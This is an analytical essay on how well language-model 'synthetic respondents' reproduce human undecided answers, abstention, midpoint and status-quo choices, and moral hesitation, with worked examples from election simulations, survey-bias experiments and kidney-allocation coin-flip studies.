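| Group | People | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided and will vote | 600 | 310 | 290 |
| Undecided but will vote | 100 | 30 | 70 |
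| Will stay home | 300 | 180 | 120 |

A simulation that makes every persona choose a candidate adds up all three rows and puts A ahead by 520 to 480, a lead of 4 points. But only the first two groups vote, so B wins by 360 to 340, or 2.9 points. The simulation predicts the wrong winner and misses the margin by almost 7 points, even though it correctly predicts which candidate each person would pick if forced to choose.

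Pollsters often drop the people who have no candidate and recalculate the percentages. This assumes that the undecided will split as the decided do, and here it leaves A ahead by 310 to 290. Removing the 300 abstainers and dividing the undecided evenly also puts A ahead, by 360 to 340, which is the reverse of the real result.

The errors can also cancel out. If the people who stay home would have split 146 to 154, the forced simulation would put B ahead by 2.8 points, which is almost exactly right, even though it counts 300 votes that nobody cast. An accurate vote share is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict who will vote.

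### German voters and non-voters

The German study *Vox Populi, Vox AI?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and Wenz, 2024) gave simulated respondents a way to abstain. The personas were based on 1,905 people who told the German Longitudinal Election Study after the 2017 federal election whether and how they had voted. Each persona included details such as the person's age, education, income, religiosity, ideology, party attachment and views on immigration and inequality. The German prompt asked whether the person had voted and, if so, for which party, and GPT-3.5 completed a sentence that began "I have". The researchers left "voted" out of that opening because it would have made "did not vote" a less likely ending.

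None of these people could be undecided, since the election was over. People who had refused to report their vote were not in the sample.

GPT-3.5 often failed to give a usable answer, though. The researchers drew five answers per persona, 9,525 in total, and 1,427 (15 percent) contained neither a party nor an abstention. Asking again up to two more times left 87 unusable answers. Those 87 belonged to 78 people, two-thirds of whom felt attached to no party, compared with 22 percent of everyone else. Pollsters would expect such people to waver. But the unusable answers included sentences that broke off and parties that didn't exist, so their number doesn't show how many simulated voters were undecided. If some did reflect ambivalence in the persona, asking again would have removed it from the results.

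In the survey, 11 percent of people said they had not voted, while GPT-3.5 simulated 16.5 percent as non-voters. Its F1-score for non-voters was 0.25. With 205 real non-voters and about 314 simulated ones, that score implies that the model correctly identified roughly 65 non-voters. This is about a third of the people who had stayed home, and about four in five of the simulated non-voters had voted.

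A statistical model that the researchers fitted to the survey did only somewhat better, scoring 0.35, which suggests that these personal details predict abstention poorly. In 84 answers, GPT-3.5 mistakenly treated the person as ineligible to vote, sometimes for being too old, although Germany has no upper age limit. Excluding those people made little difference to the results.

The survey is an imperfect standard for turnout. Official turnout in 2017 was about 76 percent, so nearly a quarter of eligible Germans did not vote, a larger share than in either the survey or the simulation. The simulation's total of 16.5 percent is closer to the official figure than the survey's, but this does not count as accuracy because the model's task was to reproduce the survey's respondents.

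Among voters, GPT-3.5 did best with people who supported the party they identified with. It got the shares of the two largest parties about right, overstated the Greens and the Left, and understated the liberal FDP and the far-right AfD. Only about half of FDP and AfD voters identified with the party they chose. Overall, 46 percent of the model's answers matched what people had reported. People without a party attachment were harder to predict, and 21 percent of them had not voted, about twice the survey average.

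### Predicted turnout in 27 countries

The 2017 result was already in GPT-3.5's training data. The same researchers and a colleague then used models to predict the 2024 European Parliament election, whose results could not have been in their training data. In *United in Diversity?*, von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues (2024) gave three models the backgrounds of about 26,000 eligible voters from a spring 2023 Eurobarometer survey and concluded that the predictions largely failed. The team ran the GPT predictions before the election, according to LMU Munich's *GPT-based predictions for the European elections differ greatly from conventional polls* (2024).

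Von der Heyde (2025), in a talk also titled *United in Diversity?*, reported the turnout figures. The prompt asked whether the person would vote and for which party, and told the model to reply with "No" or a party name if possible. A simulated respondent could therefore abstain but could not be undecided. Averaged across the countries, GPT-4 Turbo predicted a turnout of 83 percent, while the real average was 49 percent. The simulation therefore contained only a third as many abstainers as it should have, 17 percent instead of 51 percent.

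Part of this error may come from the personas, because people who agree to take surveys also tend to vote. The prompt probably causes more of it. Like the prompt in Verasight's first study, it called for a single best answer per persona, so if every persona had a 60 percent chance of voting, predicted turnout would be 100 percent.

The predictions were more accurate in countries with high turnout, as one would expect from a model that predicts nearly everyone will vote. They were less accurate when von der Heyde removed political attitudes from the personas or prompted in the local language instead of English. GPT-4 Turbo correctly predicted the winning party in 11 of the 27 countries.

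The other two models did no better on turnout. Llama 3.1 overstated it even more, while Mistral 7B, a small model, often replied that it was difficult to say with certainty and continued until its answer was cut off. This uncertainty concerned the prediction task rather than the choice between parties, although the replies can look like those of an undecided voter. Refusals can also be mistaken for indecision. In the mock elections of *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025), models, especially GPT-4o, refused to vote more often when they had to impersonate a described person. If an analyst counted these refusals as undecided voters, the undecided share would depend on which company's model she used.

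GPT-3.5 produced too many non-voters in Germany, while GPT-4 Turbo produced far too few across Europe. The studies used different models, prompts and benchmarks, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered. But because the errors went in opposite directions, simulated turnout can't be corrected by a fixed amount.

### Turnout as a probability

One way around the all-or-nothing answer is to ask for the chance that someone votes. Neruda, Bakoš and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models*, did this for the 2021 Czech parliamentary election, with personas from a survey of 3,880 adults. The model stated the probability that the person had voted and, separately, the probability of each party if she had. Each persona then added a fraction of a vote:

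contribution to a party = probability of voting × probability of that party if she votes

Someone with a 60 percent chance of voting, and a 50 percent chance of choosing a given party if she votes, adds 0.3 of a vote to that party's total. Each party's share is its total divided by the total for all parties. People who are less likely to vote count for less, and no one has to be classified as definitely voting or definitely staying home.

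The four OpenAI models used this freedom very differently. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 never gave a persona a zero chance of voting. The smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, gave 61 percent of the personas a zero chance and usually assigned them no party preferences either, so its result came from the remaining 39 percent.

The best models missed the parties' shares by about 2.5 points on average, which is comparable to good Czech pre-election polls. But this is little evidence that they simulated turnout correctly. If a model halved everyone's chance of voting, every party's total would fall by half and the shares would stay the same. Only differences in turnout between the parties' supporters affect the shares. The models also had information about the election's outcome. When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 for the result directly, without personas, its average error was 0.5 points.

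Other researchers decide who votes before the model answers any questions. *ElectionSim* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) built simulated voters from Twitter users' posts and used census data to sample them so that they resembled the people who vote in each state. Its simulation of the 2020 US presidential election picked the right winner in 47 of 51 contests (the states and Washington, DC). This is a reasonable way to estimate vote shares, but the researchers used census data, rather than the model, to separate voters from non-voters. The posts also ran until December 29, 2020, eight weeks after the election, so some users could have been writing about a result they already knew.

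### The 2026 midterms

Two tests used the 2026 US midterm elections, whose results the models could not already know. For its Senate study, Verasight created 1,000 personas in each of 14 states with competitive races and matched them to the 2024 election results and to Pew's figures on party identification. GPT-6-sol, a recent OpenAI model, gave probabilities for how each persona intended to vote. Verasight froze the forecasts five weeks before Election Day and compared them with polling averages from the same day.

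| | Simulated polls | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the two-party margin (root mean square) | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average tilt toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The error in the first row is calculated by squaring each miss before averaging, so large misses count heavily. It includes both a tilt shared by all the races and misses that vary by state. Removing the shared tilt leaves a simulated error of √(8.3² − 5.7²), or about 6.0 points, and a polling error of about 5.1. Roughly half of the polls' advantage came from leaning less toward Republicans. With only 14 races, the remaining difference is too small to support a strong conclusion.

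The two-party margin counts only people who choose a major-party candidate, so these figures exclude undecided voters and abstainers, whatever GPT-6-sol predicted for them. Verasight's abstract doesn't include an undecided share, a turnout estimate, or a rule for allocating undecided voters. Verasight's earlier national system, THESEUS, let personas be unsure about their vote, at a rate suggested in the prompt. An analyst who drops undecided people assumes they will vote like everyone else, as in the mayoral example.

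Verasight's results by group give some reason to doubt that assumption. The simulations were least accurate for young voters, independents who lean toward neither party, and people who had not voted in 2024, groups in which one would expect many late decisions and uncertain turnout. But the errors could also have come from wrong guesses about the votes of people who had firmly decided, and the group results can't separate the two explanations. Adding voting history may not be enough to fix this, because Verasight found no reliable gain in accuracy when it added real turnout records to its personas.

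The simulation usually got the direction of the differences between groups right but made them too small. In Pew's own tests, simulated respondents instead tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups (Smith 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*). A pollster correcting for this would not know in advance whether to widen or narrow the gaps.

Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026), in *Polling Without People*, simulated the elections to the House of Representatives with more elaborate personas. Each had a biography and memories of important events, and some also read the news. The model then worked through the stages that survey researchers believe people go through when they answer a question. It answered separate questions about turnout and candidate choice, so simulated voters could stay home. The abstract does not mention an undecided option or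 a rule for allocating undecided answers.

The resulting estimate put Democrats ahead by 18.7 points, while the polling average had them ahead by 8.7. Personas with only demographic details had produced a lead smaller than the polling average, so adding biographies and memories moved the estimate well past the polls. The personas that read the news seemed to favor Democrats even more, although the uncertainty was large. Asking about turnout separately did not prevent a big error. The study covers a single week and changes several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much of the error came from turnout.

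Human polls were also inaccurate this year, so they are an imperfect benchmark. Verasight reports that the national polling averages missed the House popular vote by more than 4 points. Stevenson's *Best and worst pollsters in GOP midterms bloodbath* (2026) found that, in the six Senate races rated as toss-ups, every miss of more than 5 points by five major pollsters understated the Democrats, who won all six. If the House polls erred in the same direction, the simulated lead of 18.7 points was less wrong than the ten-point gap suggests. Verasight's simulation, by contrast, erred in the same direction as the polls and by a larger margin.

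### When a forecast can ignore indecision

A forecaster could reasonably reply that a model does not need to simulate indecision to predict the final count, because ballots have no "undecided" option. A persona who wavers in October only needs the right chance of voting and the right chance of choosing each candidate in November. Simulating the right number of undecided voters is therefore neither necessary for an accurate forecast nor enough for one, since the model could still misjudge how they would vote.

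This defense works for predicting the vote count if the forecast excludes abstainers or if abstainers happen to have the same preferences as voters. The European simulation predicted a turnout of 83 percent, so it failed to exclude abstainers properly, and there is no guarantee that abstainers share voters' preferences.

The defense fails when someone presents the same numbers as a description of opinion before the vote. In one hypothetical electorate, 48 percent support A, 42 percent support B and 10 percent are undecided. In another, 53 percent firmly support A and 47 percent B. If the undecided eventually split evenly, both elections end 53 to 47, and a good forecast would be the same for both. But only in the first electorate could a strong final week still win the race for B. A newspaper that reported 53 to 47 as the state of opinion in October would be wrong about the first electorate,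 even if the final count matched its figures.

Asking a model for vote probabilities does not show how many people are undecided. When a model gives a persona a 50 percent chance of voting for A, she may be torn between the candidates, or she may have already decided in a way that her age, education and party don't reveal. Both cases add half a vote to A's expected total, which is enough for a forecast. To learn how many people are torn, the researcher has to ask the model separately whether each person has decided, and compare its answers with those of real people interviewed before the election.

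*AI polls are fake polls*, an article on Nate Silver's website, argues more broadly that the main purpose of a poll is to collect new data about what people think and feel, not to predict, and that a simulated sample is a model that collects no new data. Polls do help forecast elections, and a model could become good at that. But when a person tells an interviewer in October that she can't decide, the poll records her indecision, which the November vote count will not show.

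## Do models use middle and "keep as it is" answers the way people do?

On a rating scale, people may pick the midpoint because they can't decide or because they have thought about the issue and hold a moderate view, which is still an opinion. Midpoint answers count toward opinionation, so a simulated public can look cautious even though everyone in it has a view.

Suppose a survey asks 100 people to rate a tax plan from 1 (strongly oppose) to 5 (strongly favor) or answer "don't know".

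| Answer | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 12 | 20 |
| 3 | 16 | 50 |
| 4 | 12 | 20 |
| 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Don't know | 20 | 0 |

The average rating is 3 in both columns. The simulated public seems lukewarm, with three times as many midpoint answers as the real public, but every simulated respondent gives an opinion. The real public is divided, and a fifth of it has no view.

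Even people's midpoint answers are hard to interpret. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) lists four reasons that the psychologist Lewis Goldberg identified in 1981 for choosing the middle of a personality scale. Neither the statement nor its opposite may fit the person, she may not know enough to say, she may be unsure what the statement means, or her answer may depend too much on the situation. Only the first is neutrality. *Middle alternatives revisited*, a study of survey design, treats "neither/nor" as a way of saying "I don't know". A pollster's count of neutral people may therefore include some who have no opinion.

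### How people respond to a middle option

Schuman and Presser, who tested no-opinion filters, also studied the effect of offering a middle option. In a February 1976 experiment, they asked Americans whether the penalties for using marijuana should be more or less strict than they were. Half the respondents also heard the option "about the same as they are now", while the other half had to volunteer that answer. Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, split the results by how strongly people felt. The last row combines their two groups.

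| Strength of feeling | Middle answer when people had to volunteer it | Middle answer when the question offered it |
|---|---|---|
| Quite strong | 8% | 17% |
| Not so strong | 15% | 38% |
| Everyone | 10% | 23% |

Offering the option more than doubled its share, and the effect was largest among people with weaker feelings. Two other experiments, one about the Vietnam War, showed the same pattern. The difference between people with strong and weak feelings was not conclusive in any single experiment, but was clear when Krosnick and Schuman combined all three. Across 27 experiments, which also covered changes in wording and order, adding a middle option was the only kind of change they reliably found to affect people with weak attitudes more. They had expected this for every kind of change.

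The size of the effect varies widely. Kalton and Schuman report increases of 10 to 20 percentage points in Presser and Schuman's experiments and 15 to 49 points in another series, by Kalton and colleagues. In Presser and Schuman's work, the middle option drew proportionately from both sides, so the balance between supporters and opponents did not change. The balance did change in two of the three comparable experiments in the other series, so pollsters can't assume that adding a middle option will preserve it.

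Researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer the option. In *Middle Alternatives, Acquiescence, and the Quality of Questionnaire Data*, O'Muircheartaigh, Krosnick and Helic describe one camp that considers it necessary for measuring opinions accurately and another that sees it as an easy way to avoid taking sides. The marijuana results fit both accounts, because people with weak feelings may take the easy answer or may be content with the present penalties because they don't care much about them.

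### The same changes applied to models

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested changes of this kind on nine language models. They built 2,578 pairs of original and altered questions from Pew's American Trends Panel and drew 50 answers per question from each model. In 126 pairs, the altered version added "don't know" to the scale. In another 126, only one version had a middle option. The remaining pairs tested other effects, such as the order of the answers, or introduced misspellings, which people generally ignore.

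When a question offers "don't know" alongside a middle option, people without a stance split between the two, so fewer should choose the middle. When the middle option is removed, people should move to the mild answers on either side. Tjuatja and colleagues took these expectations from earlier survey research and did not ask people the altered questions, so they could test whether a model's answers shifted in the human direction, but not whether they shifted by the right amount. The models also answered without personas, so the results describe their general response habits, which may differ when they play a described person.

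The table gives the average change in percentage points. A negative number means the model moved in the opposite direction from people, and "n.s." marks changes too small to distinguish from zero. Llama 2 is a family of models from Meta in three sizes.

| Model | Type | Drop in middle answers when "don't know" is added | Rise in mild answers when the middle is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Base | 4.3 | 1.1 (n.s.) |
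| Llama 2 13B | Base | 4.1 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | 2.4 | 12.2 |
| Solar | Instruction-tuned | 1.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Human feedback | −1.3 (n.s.) | 20.1 |
| Llama 2 13B chat | Human feedback | −0.2 (n.s.) | 21.3 |
| Llama 2 70B chat | Human feedback | 1.6 | 26.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | Human feedback | 0.1 (n.s.) | 2.0 (n.s.) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Human feedback | −11.9 | 25.0 |

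Base models learn only to continue text. Instruction-tuned models also learn from examples of instructions and good replies, and many learn from human ratings of their answers. When the answer choices included "don't know", the base models behaved most like people, although their middle answers fell by only 2 to 4 points. Middle answers hardly changed in the chat versions of Llama 2 and rose by about 12 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

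These figures don't show how often any model said "don't know", because the measure counts only the middle option. If a model's use of the middle option stays the same, the model may have ignored "don't know" or chosen it in place of firm opinions.

Removing the middle option had a larger effect on most of the models trained with human feedback. Four of the five moved 20 to 26 points toward the mild answers, as one would expect of people. But misspelling the questions also moved the smallest chat model by 8 to 16 points on the same measure. If spelling mistakes can produce much of the change, a change in the expected direction is weak evidence that a model responds to the missing option for the same reasons people do.

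Tjuatja and colleagues also tested whether a model's uncertainty behaves like weak feelings in people. They measured uncertainty by how evenly a model's 50 answers spread over the options, from 0 (all the same) to 1 (perfectly even). If the two were alike, a missing middle option should affect a model most on the questions where it was least certain. This pattern appeared weakly in three of the nine models, was reversed in two, and was unclear in the other four.

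These models date from 2023 or earlier. Later work has also found that models don't share people's response habits, but it covers different habits. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested five newer models, including GPT-4o, for the human tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. In English, the models leaned toward answering "no", even where "no" meant agreeing. However, the models were classifying legal texts, and the questions had no middle option.

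Two studies from 2026 come closer. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* let models skip or decline questions in tests of social bias. The models did so, but having the option rarely shifted their preferences between the other answers by more than 5 points. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* varied the length of the scale on Pew opinion questions. The models' answers matched human answers much less well on two-point scales than on longer ones, and results were fairly stable on scales of four points or more. Neither study compares the same scale with and without a midpoint, so the most direct evidence still comes from the 2023 models.

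### Too many middle answers, or too few

*ChatGPT vs Social Surveys* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared the overall shape of simulated and human answers. It gave GPT-3.5 personas based on the US sample of the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs. Two questions used a scale from 1 to 10. The standard deviation measures how widely the answers spread around their average.

| Question | People: average | People: standard deviation | GPT-3.5: average | GPT-3.5: standard deviation |
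|---|---|---|---|---|
| More equal incomes, or more reward for individual effort? | 4.9 | 2.8 | 5.8 | 1.2 |
| More government responsibility, or more personal responsibility? | 5.6 | 3.0 | 5.4 | 1.4 |

If all ten numbers were equally popular, the standard deviation would be about 2.9, so people used the whole scale. Their answers clustered in the middle and at both ends, while the simulated answers formed a bell curve around the middle. On the income question, a bell curve with GPT-3.5's average and spread would put only about 2 percent of respondents at 1, 2, 9 or 10.

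The procedure also excluded answers that expressed no opinion. Whenever GPT-3.5 gave an unclear or uncertain answer, or no answer, Zhou and colleagues asked again until they got a usable one. That took two rounds for the income questions and five for the questions about gender roles. The model's uncertainty could therefore appear in the data only as a moderate score.

The gender questions show that a bias toward the middle doesn't fully explain the bunching. Most of them had four answers and no midpoint, and nearly all the simulated respondents gave whichever answer was most common among people. GPT-3.5 seems to have produced the typical answer to both the gender and income questions, and on the ten-point income scale that answer is near the middle.

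Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, found that a much larger set of models chose the midpoint of the rating scale too often and the ends too rarely. They gave 37 models the profiles of Lithuanian employees who had rated 68 statements about their work and about change in their organizations. Each simulated employee's answers also varied less from statement to statement, with a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for a real employee.

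Their follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), extended the test to 47 ordinary language models and 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the scale instead of text. All of them used the midpoint at least as often as people did. A decision model can't refuse a question or give an unreadable answer. Unless the researcher adds a don't-know option, it can represent a lack of opinion only by spreading its probabilities across the scale.

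How the researcher turns those probabilities into an answer can also create midpoints. Suppose a model gives one persona these chances on a five-point scale: 40 percent for 1, 10 percent each for 2, 3 and 4, and 30 percent for 5. There are three ways to read them:

- The expected score is 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 4) + 0.3 × 5 = 2.8, which rounds to 3.
- The most probable answer is 1.
- A random draw gives 3 only one time in ten.

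Rounding turns a persona who would probably feel strongly one way or the other into a neutral one. It was the default method in *Probable but Not Valid*, and Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that the averaged probabilities came much closer to the human distribution than the rounded answers. Rounding can't explain the excess of neutral answers in the ordinary models, which gave their scores directly. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) attributes this kind of excess to asking for a number directly, which it says draws models toward "typical" answers.

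On other questions, the simulated answers cluster away from the middle. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, 80 percent of Gemini's simulated respondents and 89 percent of GPT-5-mini's said they were "quite interested" in politics, compared with 33 percent of people. Only 5 to 8 percent of the simulated respondents were hardly or not at all interested, compared with 55 percent of people. This matters for don't-know answers too, because people with little interest in politics give more of them. The neutral answer on the value of a degree also disappeared from Verasight's simulation.

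So the reports of too many middle answers and the reports of too few mostly describe one tendency. Simulated respondents tend to choose the same answer, one that seems typical, and this is the midpoint on some questions but not on others. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, the most popular option on each question took, on average, about 46 percent of simulated answers and 30 percent of human ones.

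Some models show the reverse problem. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) cites a test of 43 models by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who used questions from the American Community Survey and found answers more evenly spread than people's. They also found that the order of the options affected the answers. This may explain part of the even spread, because a model that tends to pick the first option regardless of its content will appear to favor all options equally once a researcher shuffles them. Answering habits also differ between companies' models, so a correction that works for one model could make another worse. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026), the Korean model EXAONE gave answers that were too high, in a way that suggests a tendency to agree, while Gemini tended toward the low end of the scale.

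### Leaving things as they are

There is very little direct evidence on status-quo answers. On Verasight's zoning question, the status-quo answer was the most common among people but not in the simulation. That result comes from one question and one small model. Tjuatja and colleagues included a question on whether the US military should be reduced, increased or "kept about as is", but they averaged its results with those of other middle-option questions. Most of the sample items from those other questions have a neutral or average answer in the middle.

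The findings on rating scales don't show how a model would use a status-quo answer. Many surveys ask whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount on, for example, schools. A model that favors middle positions would exaggerate satisfaction with current spending, while one that gives each persona the position it associates with her party would understate it. To find out which happens, researchers would have to report the share choosing "about the right amount" separately for people and simulated respondents, and they seldom do so in published simulation studies.

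Even a perfect simulation could fail such a test if its answer options didn't match the ones people were offered. The General Social Survey, a long-running US study, asks whether divorce should be easier or more difficult to obtain than it is now. Its codebook entry, *divlaw*, also lists "stay as is" as a recorded answer, although the question doesn't mention it. A researcher who copies the codebook's answers into a prompt therefore offers simulated respondents an answer that people had to volunteer. In the marijuana experiment, offering the answer instead of leaving people to volunteer it made a difference of 13 percentage points. The answer's position also matters. Krosnick and Schuman tested a version of the divorce question that did offer "stay as it is now". In a 1982 survey, reading that option last instead of second changed the results by about 8 points.

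Market researchers face a similar problem in choice experiments, in which people choose between products and can often decline them all. Suppose 30 of 100 shoppers would buy brand A, 20 would buy brand B and 50 would buy neither. A simulation in which nobody declines might split 60 to 40, which gets the brands' relative popularity right but doubles total sales. "Neither" can also mean that a shopper dislikes both products, prefers to keep what she owns or can't decide, so matching the number of "neither" answers wouldn't show whether the model had reproduced shoppers' reasons for giving them.

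Taiwan would be a natural place to study status-quo answers, because keeping the present arrangement is a major position in its debate over independence or unification with China. The best-known survey question has separate answers for keeping the status quo indefinitely and for keeping it for now and deciding later. The first is a policy preference, while the second is closer to being undecided.

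*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated answers to a Taiwanese telephone survey conducted after the January 2024 elections. The study gave three open models five demographic details about each respondent and their answers to 28 questions, and asked the models to predict their answers to 14 others. The prompt also included the distribution of answers in the population. But the sovereignty question runs from 0 for independence to 10 for unification and doesn't name the status quo, so people might choose 5 because they support the present arrangement, are torn, or have never thought about it.

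The models did unusually badly on this question. On average, they predicted the exact number for 23 percent of respondents, while a random forest, a statistical method trained on other respondents' answers, got 56 percent right. Across all 14 questions, the best model got 52 percent right, close to the random forest's 58. The random forest probably got so many right on an 11-point scale because a large group of people gave the same number, most likely 5. Two of the models spread their answers 12 and 24 percent more widely than people did, which would fit with putting too few respondents in that group. Ku and colleagues don't report how many people chose each number, so this can't be confirmed.

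They suggest that answers on the scale are hard to predict because it combines several attitudes and, more tentatively, that safety training made the models evasive on a sensitive subject. If 5 was the popular answer, though, choosing the middle should have made the models more accurate. And removing the safety training raised accuracy on the sovereignty question from 12 to 18.5 percent for Google's Gemma 3 but lowered it from 28 to 19 percent for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

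The same models had the opposite problem when they predicted views of a strong leader who ignores parliament and elections. This question had five answers, with "neither good nor bad" in the middle, and the simulated answers were spread less than half as widely as people's. The random forest's predictions had an even narrower spread, so some of the bunching probably comes from predicting individuals from limited information, whatever the method.

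The study does not simulate nonresponse. Ku and colleagues excluded people with too much missing data and kept between 593 and 610 of the 1,206 respondents for each question. People who didn't answer the sovereignty question therefore have no simulated answer to compare.

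## Do models hesitate over moral choices where people do?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and language models handle a choice between two patients when only one kidney is available. A pollster can't offer "keep things as they are" as an answer here, as they could on a question about zoning. Someone who can't or won't choose between the patients has to leave the decision to chance or to another person.

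Each question describes two patients by age, number of dependent children and drinks per day before diagnosis. The patient who isn't chosen will stay on dialysis and will probably die within a year. In nine of the 14 pairs, the patients differ in only one respect. In one of the other five, both patients are 32, but A has one child and had one drink a day, while B has two children and had two drinks a day.

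The pairs came from *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), which had asked 60 Americans recruited online to choose a patient in each pair. Dickerson and colleagues gave the pairs to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3. Each model went through the series 60 times and had access to its earlier answers from the same run.

About 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority choice among people. The share of answers that went against a model's own majority choice ranged from 0.2 percent for Llama 3.3 to 6 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. These figures show how much answers varied, not how often the models agreed with people. When the patients differed only in their number of children, Claude usually favored the one with fewer, while most people favored the one with more. When choosing between the two 32-year-olds, GPT-4o chose B all 60 times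 and Llama 3.3 chose A all 60 times.

However, sixty runs of one model are not equivalent to a sample of sixty people. The models answered without personas, and one person who took the same survey 60 times might also repeat her answers. Dickerson and colleagues reply that they are not treating a model as a population. They argue that a single system in real use may answer the same kind of question many times, and its answers would hide a disagreement that exists among people. This is a good reason to worry about a model that gives advice, but it bears only indirectly on simulated publics, where the personas are supposed to supply the variety.

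### When a coin flip is allowed

McElfresh and colleagues gave another 62 people the same questions with a third option, "flip a coin". They chose it in 275 of 930 answers, or 30 percent. The number who did so ranged from 7 to 35 per question. On the question where 35 people chose the coin, 54 of the 60 people who weren't offered it had picked the same patient, so even a 90 percent majority can include many people who would rather not decide.

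Coin flips also complicate the count. The table combines all 15 questions in the human study.

| How the answers are counted | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Everyone had to choose | 83% |
| Coin flips allowed, then dropped | 89% |
| Coin flips allowed, then split evenly between the patients | 77% |

Neither way of handling the coin flips reproduces the forced-choice result, and McElfresh and colleagues found both differences statistically significant. If the two groups of people were otherwise alike, about 71 percent of the hesitant answers would have gone to the more popular patient under a forced choice, which means the hesitant leaned the same way as everyone else, but less strongly.

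The models rarely chose the third option, flipping a coin. DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash never did so at the lowest or highest randomness setting. At the highest setting, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 flipped almost every time, but they also produced a lot of gibberish, and the researchers asked again until they got a clear decision, so those coin flips look more like a malfunction than hesitation. Dickerson and colleagues also tried other third options, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney".

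Hiding a model's earlier answers made a small difference. Gemini 1.5 Pro then always flipped a coin on two pairs of patients who differed only in how much they drank. But hiding the answers did not bring the models closer to people overall.

In a larger study by McElfresh and colleagues, 26 of 132 people never chose to flip a coin in 40 questions. A model that never does so would behave like some people, but it would misrepresent the other 106, who did so at least once.

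### Why people hesitate

In that larger study, McElfresh and colleagues tried to work out why people flip a coin. People are commonly assumed to do it when the two options seem about equally good. Philosophers and psychologists have suggested that people may also do it because they find both options bad, find both too good to give up, or see that each is better in some respect. The researchers turned these ideas into rules that a computer can test.

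Each rule assumes that a person assigns every patient a value, calculated from age, drinking and number of children, with weights that differ from person to person. It then gives a score to each of the three answers. Under the near-tie rule, the scores are:

- choose A: value of A − value of B
- choose B: value of B − value of A
- flip a coin: a fixed threshold, which is higher for more hesitant people

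The highest score doesn't always win, because the model assumes some randomness in people's answers:

probability of an answer = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all three answers

Suppose a person's threshold is 0.5 and she values A 0.3 points more than B. The scores for A, B and a coin flip are 0.3, −0.3 and 0.5, so she chooses A 36 percent of the time, B 20 percent and the coin flip 44 percent. If she values A 2 points more than B, the chance of a coin flip falls to 18 percent.

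For each of the 106 people who flipped at least once, the researchers estimated the weights and threshold from 20 answers and used them to predict the other 20. The last column of the table shows each method's median score converted into the probability that the method typically gave to the answers people chose.

| Method | A person flips a coin when | People it predicted best | Typical probability of the real answer |
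|---|---|---|---|
| Near tie | The values are close | 29 | 43% |
| Large gap | The values are far apart | 11 | 41% |
| Both bad | Both values are low | 8 | 41% |
| Both good | Both values are high | 22 | 44% |
| Conflict | Neither patient is better in every respect | 0 | 39% |
| Standard choice model | – | 5 | 41% |
| Random answers | – | 1 | 33% |
| Neural network | – | 30 | 32% |

The neural network predicted some people's answers very well, but it typically did worse than random guessing because it had memorized the first 20 answers and was overconfident about the rest.

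McElfresh and colleagues conclude that near ties can't explain everyone's indecision. The good performance of the "both good" rule supports this, but the evidence that different people follow different rules is weaker. The rules' typical probabilities are within a few points of each other, and with only 20 answers to predict per person, several rules would each fit some people best by chance. The large-gap rule is also psychologically implausible, because it predicts that people hesitate most when one patient is clearly preferable.

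When two patients both seem highly deserving but not equally so, someone following the "both good" rule would often flip a coin. A model simulating that person would choose confidently if it hesitated only over near ties.

### Training on human decisions

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models on the larger study's data, which means training them further on examples. They trained the models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people, 3,960 in total, and tested them on each person's remaining ten. They did this separately for people who had to choose and for people who could flip a coin. The table shows the percentage of human decisions that each model predicted correctly.

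| Model | Forced choice: before | Forced choice: after | Coin flip allowed: before | Coin flip allowed: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54 | 69 | 41 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 74 | 46 | 59 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58 | 77 | 45 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56 | 72 | 41 | 56 |

Before training, none of the four models ever flipped a coin, so they got every human coin flip wrong. After training they flipped often, but more than 60 percent of their flips came in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases where the person had flipped. If people flipped 30 percent of the time, as in the smaller study, coin flips placed at random would be wrong 70 percent of the time. So the training may have taught the models roughly how often people hesitate, but little about which cases make them hesitate.

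Some of these misses were unavoidable. The models' input described only the two patients, not the person deciding, so their predictions could not reflect whether that person flipped coins often or never. People also change their minds. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, found that simple AI models predicted people's moral choices less well when those choices were unstable, and that the predictions got worse over time.

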